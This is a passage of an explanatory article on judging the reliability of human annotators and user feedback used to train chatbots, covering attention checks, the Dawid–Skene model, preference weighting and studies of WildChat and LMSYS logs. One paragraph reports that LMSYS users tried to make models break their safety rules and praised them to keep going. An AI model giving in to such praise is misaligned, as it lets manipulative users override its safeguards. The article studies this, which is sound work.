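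Rettig and Blom also found that younger people, men and people with little education were less likely to follow the hidden instruction. Excluding everyone who missed it would have cut the share of people with low education from 15.5% to 13.2% and raised the share of women from 48.2% to 51.6%. Some of the young respondents whom Pew's filters flagged may therefore have been truthful about their age and merely inattentive, though this seems less likely for those who claimed to have been in space.

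Excluding people who fail attention checks may also skew a sample's psychological traits. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 919 people who met all the study's requirements with 33 who repeatedly failed attention checks. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on ADHD, autism and anxiety. An attention check could plausibly exclude people with attention difficulties from research on those difficulties. But careless respondents also answer questionnaires about ADHD carelessly. Someone who clicks at random will score near the middle of the scale, which is often far above the typical healthy score, and so will seem to have symptoms.

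Excluding people who fail attention checks is safe if, when paying attention, they would have answered like the people who remain. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* discusses the assumptions involved. If exclusion leaves a group underrepresented, researchers can correct part of the imbalance by giving more weight to its remaining members, as Mercer did separately for each filter. But weighting cannot recover opinions that only the excluded people held. For example, if a filter removes the least educated young men, the remaining young men will count for more, but they may want different things from a chatbot than the men who were removed.

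Rettig and Blom recommend writing shorter questions instead of removing people who don't read long ones. This keeps more of the sample and prevents some careless answers. It doesn't help against impostors, who often read the questions closely.

### Paying for honest answers

Collectors can also reward honest answers, even when nobody knows the right answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 10% of annotators prefer a blunt reply but the group predicted only 5%, those who chose it get a high score even though they are in the minority. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each person can expect the group to underestimate their own opinion.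 Under Prelec's assumptions, honest answers then have the highest expected score. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their score made them more truthful. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, report that the method also improved honesty in large surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers would be distributed. In a marketing survey without such a benchmark, the payments changed the answers, but the researchers could not check whether the new ones were more honest. People also have to make an extra prediction for every question and trust a scoring rule that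 few of them will understand. The method offers little protection against a troll who doesn't care about the money, or an impostor who earns more from getting into the study than from a good score.

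## Estimating reliability from the labels, and telling error from disagreement

When several people label the same items, a developer can compare their answers to estimate each person's reliability from the labels alone. The developer can then give more weight to labels from reliable annotators instead of removing the unreliable ones.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which gives every annotator equal weight. It works well when they are about equally good and make their mistakes independently.

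It can work badly when some annotators are much better than others. Suppose that Ana answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, while Ben and Carla each answer 60% correctly. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% |
| Ana and one of the others | 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% |
| Ben and Carla, but not Ana | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% |
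| Total | 79.2% |

The developer paid for three people and got worse answers than Ana would have given alone.

A weighted vote solves this problem if the developer knows how accurate each person is. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. Ana's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so Ana always wins and the result is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and "yes" and "no" are equally common, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate. The weights are logarithms of odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. An answer from Ana has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, while Ben and Carla together have odds of only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. It would take six people like Ben, all disagreeing with Ana, to outvote her.

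Suppose Dan, who is right only 10% of the time, replaces Carla. The accuracy of a majority vote falls to 58%. But Dan's weight is −2.20, so a "yes" from him counts as strong evidence for "no", and the weighted vote is right 92% of the time. Including a consistent liar like Dan therefore gives a more accurate result than using Ana's answers alone. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time and gets a weight of zero.

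### The Dawid–Skene model

Developers usually don't know how accurate their annotators are, but the pattern of agreement contains clues. Ana agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Carla 58% of the time, while Ben and Carla agree with each other only 52% of the time. For two people with accuracies *p* and *q* who make independent errors, the rate of agreement *a* follows the rule

2a − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

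Three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. For Ana, they give (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 90%. The developer has found the best annotator without knowing any of the correct answers.

This takes a lot of data. Ben and Carla would have to label the same 2,400 or so items before their 52% agreement was clearly distinguishable from the 50% that two people clicking at random would reach.

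A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general version of this idea in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody sees, and it gives each annotator an error table instead of a single accuracy score. Here is a table for someone who is quick to call a chatbot's replies unsafe:

| | Marks it unsafe | Marks it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is unsafe | 95% | 5% |
| Reply is safe | 60% | 40% |

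A single accuracy score would not show that this person's "safe" labels are more informative than their "unsafe" ones. An "unsafe" label raises the odds that a reply really is unsafe by a factor of only 1.6 (95/60), while a "safe" label lowers those odds by a factor of 8 (40/5).

The true labels would reveal the error tables, and the error tables would reveal the true labels, but the developer has neither. The usual solution is to estimate them in turn, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

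1. Guess each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and fill in each annotator's table by counting how often they gave each answer. Also count how common each true label is.
3. Use these numbers to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Return to the second step with the new probabilities. An item that is 80% likely to be unsafe now counts as 0.8 of an unsafe item and 0.2 of a safe one. Stop when the numbers barely change.

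In the first round, Ana agrees with the majority 82% of the time, while Ben and Carla each do so 76% of the time. This small difference correctly suggests that Ana is more reliable than Ben and Carla, and the difference grows in later rounds.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on 1,500 yes/no items and 12 simulated annotators. Five were experts, five were mediocre and two were right no more than half the time. With three to seven votes per item, the model's accuracy was six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote's. The advantage fell to about three points without the two worst annotators. It grew to 9–11 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern the model can capture because it uses an error table for each annotator instead of a single score.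 The simulated annotators made independent errors, as the model assumes, so the gains may be smaller on real data.

Later models add assumptions about why annotators make mistakes. GLAD accounts for the difficulty of each item and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where *a* is the annotator's ability and *b* is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower a good annotator's estimated ability only slightly. MACE assumes that a person either gives the true answer or ignores the item and answers from habit, and it estimates how often each person answers from habit. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses GLAD, MACE, Dawid–Skene and majority vote as established baselines.

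### A truthful majority or a lying one

The equation for Ana has a second solution. If (2p − 1)² is 0.64, then 2p − 1 could also be −0.8, which would make her accuracy 10%. Ben and Carla would then be right 40% of the time. The three would agree with one another exactly as often as before, and the developer would see the same labels, but every estimated true label would be the opposite.

More data doesn't help, because both solutions fit any number of labels equally well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that labels from three informative annotators are enough to fit the yes/no version of the model, but only after someone has specified which way round the answers go. Starting from a majority vote settles this by assuming that most people are right most of the time. Ilagan instead assumed, in a model for chatbot trolls, that most messages were safe.

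Items with known answers provide better evidence. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted set of items and started each annotator's error table from their mistakes on those items.

The other important assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose Carla opens two more accounts and enters the same labels on all three. The accounts always agree, so the model will estimate that they are almost perfect and treat Carla's answers as the truth. Ana's estimated accuracy will be 58%, which is how often she agrees with Carla. The same thing can happen without cheating, for example if most annotators skim long answers and assume they are better.

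### Using reliability estimates to train a chatbot

A chatbot developer can use these methods on preference data if several people have judged each pair of responses. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that ordinary training gives a 3–2 vote the same weight as a 5–0 vote. Their alternative, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first applies the Dawid–Skene model. Each judgment is "first response better", "tie" or "second response better", so an annotator's error table has three rows and three columns. The annotator's reliability score is the probability of giving the correct answer, averaged over the three possible correct answers. A random guesser would score 0.33.

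The most probable true label then determines which response counts as better. If the most probable label is a tie, the comparison drops out of training.

RGPO also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Let *P* be the share of the vote for one response, with each vote counted in proportion to the voter's reliability and ties left out. The entropy

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

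is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The comparison's weight in training is

½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H) / λ))

where λ controls how sharply the weights differ. If λ is 1 and all five voters are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. Unanimous comparisons therefore count about 1.7 times as much as the closest ones. When Huang and colleagues used 1 − H directly as the weight, which reduces a 3–2 vote to 0.03, most of the benefit disappeared. They think the smaller weights made training too weak overall.

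The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The training data was MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The basic training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Both benchmarks measure how often the model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model.

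| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the roughly three-point gain comes from the reliability estimates, since the agreement weights alone did little. The estimates also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so the model trained on fewer close calls. Removing the judgments annotators were least sure about helped less.

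Huang and colleagues tried two models, two datasets and three training methods. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest gains came where ordinary training had performed very badly. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, one method reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score after training was 26.1%, which was still lower than before training.

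HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose rating came first in the list as one person, everyone whose rating came second as another, and so on. The gains on that dataset may therefore have little to do with the reliability of individuals. In MultiPref, most of the people with very low scores had labelled only a few items, so their scores were poor estimates of their ability. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, so we don't know whether people would notice the improvement.

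### When there is no single right answer

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label. That is reasonable if annotators are checking a date or looking for a bug, but two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

Suppose a minority group finds 40 of 100 messages insulting, everyone else considers those 40 harmless, and everybody agrees about the other 60. If most annotators belong to the majority, the model will treat the majority's view as correct and rate a careful minority annotator as 60% accurate. Someone who reads one message in five and guesses the rest would get the same score. The guesser disagrees with the majority in both directions, while the minority annotator only marks more messages as insulting. But the model uses this difference only to discount the minority annotator's "insulting" labels.

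*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of thinking the "noisy sensor" fallacy. It reviews 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences and argues that majority votes and statistical models often erase the views of minorities. One study in the review found that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. In another, annotators in conflict zones disagreed on up to 71% of possible hate speech, and local experts had to discuss the differences to resolve them.

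They also point out that workers who fear losing their pay try to guess which answer the client wants. Scoring workers by how often they agree with others gives them another reason to guess, and may produce a consensus that few of them believe in.

These are good reasons not to treat agreement as proof of quality, but they don't show how much disagreement is legitimate, and the review doesn't estimate it. A developer who accepted every label as a valid perspective would also accept labels from trolls and from people who never read the question.

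The Dawid–Skene model can turn a real split of opinion into near certainty. If 100 people are each right 60% of the time and they split 60 to 40, the odds that the larger side is right are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. This calculation is correct for 100 unreliable measurements of one fact, but not for 100 people who hold two different opinions.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) found this effect in two sets of safety ratings, from 172 and 123 people. The model assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. These probabilities depended on estimates that raters had only a 50% to 61% chance of recognizing safe content. Kohli interprets this as the model counting legitimate disagreement as incompetence. He acknowledges that the comparison uses the raw split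 of votes as its standard, which someone who believes in a single true answer would reject. Some raters may also have been careless, which would lower the estimates too.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

A developer can learn more by asking people why they chose a label and, later, whether they still agree with it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs, with the option of choosing more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

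A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it. One item said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to decide whether it followed that an insert can cost as much as $5. One person said yes, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected their own reason. Two others said the text didn't give a maximum price, and they stood by their answer.

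The annotators confirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. The 500 items had 878 different labels between them before the second round and 749 after it, so about 15% of the labels were errors. The remaining items still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That rise alone would be weak evidence that the deleted labels were errors, because deleting unusual labels tends to raise agreement, but here the people who had given the labels decided which ones to delete.

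Having annotators judge each other's reasons, rather than their own, gives a different result. A fourth label for the newspaper item was "contradiction", because the text mentions cents and not dollars. The annotator who gave it later rejected it, but two of the other three accepted it. A majority vote of the other annotators would therefore have kept this label, but across the whole dataset that rule was stricter than self-judgment and left 642 labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose self-judgment, which protects a lone dissenter from the majority. But it also treats an honest change of mind as an error, and a troll can confirm a false label.

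The procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly 20 minutes of annotator time per item in total. The annotators were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics, and paid crowd workers might explain their labels less carefully. The items also came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so 15% is not a typical error rate.

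*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models, which wrote reasons for each label and then scored how well the reasons supported it. The models found a reason for nearly every possible label, an average of about three labels per item, compared with 1.8 for people. Models gave much lower scores when they scored their reasons side by side instead of one at a time, and one model's average fell from 0.85 to 0.65. After the weakest reasons were removed, the remaining labels came closer to the answers of 100 crowd workers. Removing the errors that the models found also improved a trained classifier more than removing those found by people.

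This would be far cheaper than a second round with human annotators. But if a model can generate a justification for almost any label, the justification shows only that someone could have had a reason for it, not whether the person who clicked on "contradiction" had that reason or wasn't paying attention.

### One true answer for each group

Another reply to the objection is to change the model's assumption. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators has its own true label for every item, that attentive annotators give their group's label, and that inattentive annotators answer from habit. If most members of a minority mark a message as insulting, the model keeps that as the minority's answer, but it still gives a low score to a member who marks messages at random.

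Ivey and colleagues tested this on 500 items and 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority. As the two groups disagreed more often, older methods increasingly got the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it was built on the same assumptions.

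Recovering the view of a small group takes many more labels. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time. At 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. If a developer picks five annotators at random for each item and 10% of the pool belongs to the minority, 59% of items will have no minority annotator. Recruiting more people from the minority would help more than buying extra labels from everyone.

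On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than those trained on majority votes or on all the individual ratings. For offensiveness ratings, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about what is offensive for reasons unrelated to the age, gender, race or education groups they tested. If a person disagreed with most of their own group, NUTMEG would count that as an error.

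NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as input, and this usually comes from unverified self-reports. If only 40% of the people who claim to belong to a small group really do, as in the earlier example, the model may treat the impostors' view as the group's and rate the real members as unreliable.

A developer can avoid groups by training on the full split of votes. If 62 out of 100 people choose an answer, the model learns to give it a probability of 62%. In Kohli's experiments with sentence pairs, models trained this way were better at predicting which items people would disagree about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64, compared with 0.49 after training on majority labels. Learning which items were contested took between 20 and 50 annotators per item, while most datasets have three to five.

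The full split also includes everyone's mistakes, so a few people clicking at random can make a unanimous verdict look contested. This may be why, in the politeness experiment, even a simple majority vote often gave better results than the individual ratings.

Developers can also decide openly whose judgment should count. Munir and colleagues describe jury learning, in which a model predicts how different annotators would rate an item and the developer chooses the make-up of the jury. In one study, changing the jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. The method makes the developer state who is on the jury, whereas in a majority vote that depends on who happened to sign up. The developer still has to judge which jury is right.

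### Annotators who contradict themselves

All these methods treat an annotator's answer as a sign of a stable view, whether their own or their group's. Ghafouri and colleagues question this with data from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. They compared the scores the same person gave to responses to similar prompts, and counted a conflict if two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of these pairs of prompts.

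The figure needs care because Ghafouri and colleagues report two different counts of conflicts at the same level of similarity. One is 136 of 683 pairs (20%), and the other, in an appendix, is 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The median fits the appendix count much better.

More importantly, although 135 of the 136 conflicts involved identical prompts, only 65 involved identical responses. In more than half of the conflicts, the annotator gave different scores to different responses, which is what a developer wants. The same is probably true of many pairs in the larger count, since PRISM participants rated several models' responses to the same message. The conflict rate in that count was 54% for loosely similar prompts and 55% for identical ones. If differences between the prompts had caused the conflicts, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike. The 56% is therefore poor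 evidence that the typical annotator is careless or has no stable preferences.

Some annotators did contradict themselves. In 44 of the conflicts, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
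|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A correct answer about geocaching scored 89 and 15 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These causes are guesses about what people were thinking. Someone who rated a greeting at both 10 and 100 may have had no opinion about it, or may equally have moved the slider without looking. They may also have scored it relative to the other responses on the screen, in which case both scores could be sincere. Because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only conflicts, we can't tell from the 44 cases how often people rate identical responses consistently.

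They argue that carelessness is not the main explanation, because the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks. This is weak evidence, since most of the bogus respondents in Pew's 2020 study also passed a trap question. Their better argument is that the contradictions depended on the content and wording of the prompt, which random clicking would not explain.

The wording effect shows up in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases, and by no more than 15 points in 71%.

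In one pair, two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49, so the contradictions were mostly random noise that cancelled out. In another pair, two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed, so adding more annotators would not have removed the error. The percentages may not apply to other prompts, because there were only three pairs and a single researcher judged them to be equivalent.

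More inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues describe these annotators as more permissive, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. Random answers average about 50, so if attentive people rate most prompts above 50, someone who clicks at random will look permissive even with no view on harm.

A collector can measure this kind of inconsistency by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Unlike a Dawid–Skene score, this test doesn't penalize a consistent member of a minority. But it can't show whether two consistent people who disagree have different values or understood the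 question differently, so the collector has to ask them why they answered as they did.

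## Feedback from users of deployed products

Users of deployed apps give explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from the user's behaviour, such as a rephrased question or an angry reply. Trolls can abuse both kinds, and even sincere feedback is hard to interpret.

### What the signals can mean

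| Signal | Obvious reading | Other possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer was good | The user liked the tone, or was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs down | The answer was bad | The answer was right but unwelcome, such as a justified refusal |
| Repeated or rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear, or the user wants more of the same |
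| Complaint | The answer was wrong | The user misunderstood a correct answer |
| Thanks | The problem is solved | Politeness, or an error that the user has not noticed |
| Very fast next message | The user did not read the answer | The first line contained all the user needed |
| Silence | The user was satisfied | The user gave up |

Silence is especially hard to interpret because both satisfied and angry users often stop replying. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found praise in only 1.25% of users' messages to ChatGPT, and point out that satisfied users often end the conversation instead. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at 2,000 complaints to a popular Chinese assistant and found that more than 83% of the conversations ended as soon as the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

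Repeated requests are also ambiguous. One ChatGPT user asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more. Jin and colleagues count the last request as another attempt at the same task, which suggests dissatisfaction, but the user may have liked the earlier lists and wanted a longer one.

Sincere users can also be wrong. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, notes that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that has a subtle mistake.

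### Who gives feedback

Users rarely press the feedback buttons. At Google, 372 programmers rated about 0.6% of the assistant's turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. In 40,000 conversations with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted 65 dislikes, but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones.

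Users who leave ratings are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of Anthropic's Claude and cautions that very good and very bad conversations are probably overrepresented. Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, 500 delight the user, 9,000 are fine and 500 make the user angry. If 4% of the delighted users, 0.1% of the contented ones and 10% of the angry ones leave a rating, the developer receives 29 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. Most of the ratings are negative, although 95% of the answers were fine or better. The developer could still use ratings to compare two versions of the chatbot, as long as both attract the same kinds of users with the same rating habits.

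*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) warns that people who see no benefit in giving feedback may give meaningless responses if they can't avoid it. Making everyone rate each answer would therefore not necessarily help.

Implicit feedback covers many more conversations than ratings do. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of the programmers' messages. It labeled about 8% of turns positive or negative, over 13 times as many as had ratings. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger. After a correction for this, its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample.

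### Feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS logs

Most companies keep their chat logs private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the ranking site Chatbot Arena, where people often test models rather than use them for a task. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, published in July 2025, examined both.

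The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback. The four kinds were rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but less well on which kind (0.60).

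Feedback was very common by this definition. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Nearly all the feedback was negative.

Other studies of WildChat give much lower figures. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, found feedback in only about 18% of follow-up messages. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, about 45% of follow-ups were praise or new attempts at the same task. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since the hand-labelled conversations were unusually long and people give more feedback later in a conversation. The definitions also differ. Peng and colleagues counted a message as neutral unless it contained strong evidence of the user's opinion, whereas the July 2025 study counted a request for more detail as negative feedback. In one conversation, a user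 asked what hoods mean in a fictional world and then how its social classes see them. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback, though it could just be the next thing the user wanted to know.

The July 2025 study used GPT-4o-mini to label messages for a larger analysis. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The results that follow therefore rest on rather noisy labels.

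The researchers compared prompts that led to praise, complaints or neither. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the clearest and most demanding, so users may have been praising good answers to difficult questions. In LMSYS, the praised prompts were the worst, and many came from people who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would train the model to give in to these users.

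Refusals did not explain most of the complaints. About 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat were refusals, and refusals were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### When training on feedback helped

In the same study, the researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest was to make praised answers more likely and criticized answers less likely. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers for the small models to imitate, either with or without seeing the user's complaint.

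The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones. GPT-4 graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticized ones | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
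| New answers to random prompts | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but much worse scores on the hard questions. New answers to random prompts worked best on the hard questions. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required no feedback.

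The researchers suggest that the harder questions already state exactly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the question less closely. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. If a model is trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, it learns one person's diet, which the next person who asks for pasta may not share.

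### Does feedback tell a model anything new?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that AI judges overlook how it improves answers. They test whether a model can repair a faulty answer better when it is given the user's feedback.

To be sure there was something to repair, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant an error in each. The model swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The model also wrote feedback explaining how to fix the error. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations.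 The table shows how often the revised answer fixed the problem.

| Test | Model revising the answer | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even very limited feedback helped a little. When the feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong, as a thumbs down does, the models fixed 90% and 60% of the planted errors.

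Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revised answers without seeing the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, so a good judge should have preferred it. With real feedback, the judge chose that revision in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, and otherwise chose the other answer or called a tie. Judges tended to miss the same errors that models failed to fix on their own, and they gave too much credit for changes in style.

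This is a good reason to doubt studies that use one model to decide whether feedback has improved another. It may explain part of the poor WildBench results, since GPT-4 graded those answers. But the experiments with planted errors used feedback that was always correct, so they don't measure how often real users are right. With real feedback, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has seen the request even if the request was mistaken. The automated check for this also agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance (0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

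The two papers also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a model the feedback while it revised the answer, but they did not train the model. A complaint can be very useful for correcting one answer without teaching the model how to answer the next person. They acknowledge this problem, and when they had a model decide which pieces of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, it accepted only 47.9%.

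### Choosing which users to learn from

Jin and colleagues, whose work at Meta appeared in September 2025, used WildChat to train a model on its users' corrections. They first removed many of the users and conversations:

| Rule | What it assumes | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| At least three conversations per user | Fewer don't reveal a person's preferences | Newcomers, and people who disliked the chatbot and never came back |
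| No more than 100 conversations per user | Heavier use usually comes from automated programs | People who use a chatbot all day for work |
| No more than 10 turns per conversation | Long conversations lose focus | People who patiently work through a difficult problem |
| English only | English speakers' feedback is enough for this purpose | Everyone who writes in another language |
| A language model selects users who give meaningful feedback | The model can recognize it | Quiet or terse users, and those whose complaints the model doesn't understand |

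The limit on turns removes some of the richest material, since Jin and colleagues themselves found that 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn contain feedback on an earlier attempt. The minimum of three conversations may make users look happier than they are, because a person who had one terrible experience is likely to have left before a third conversation.

For the remaining users, a model summarized each person's preferences from their past conversations and rewrote answers to address their complaints. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original answer. They then trained the rewriting model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals.

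With this last filter, training improved the model's win rate by 23.4 percentage points in an automated test that imitated users' judgments, compared with only 2.5 points without it. Human judgments also supported the benefit, as ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of cases. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges miss the corrections that models can't make by themselves, so the reward model may also be discarding some of the most informative complaints.

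Another weakness comes from how Jin and colleagues processed the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they replaced them with answers from Meta's Llama model but kept the users' messages. Someone who complained that ChatGPT had ignored half of a question may now appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that covered all of it.

In one comparison, data from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount of data from only 10. Strict rules about who counts as a good user can therefore reduce quality as well as improve it.

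### WildReward and complaints about refusals

Peng and colleagues used a later version of WildChat to train a reward model directly on feedback, without asking anyone to compare two answers. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed requests of fewer than five words, answers of fewer than ten words, and conversations with a history of more than 20 turns. The limit on answers would remove short refusals such as "I can't help with that."

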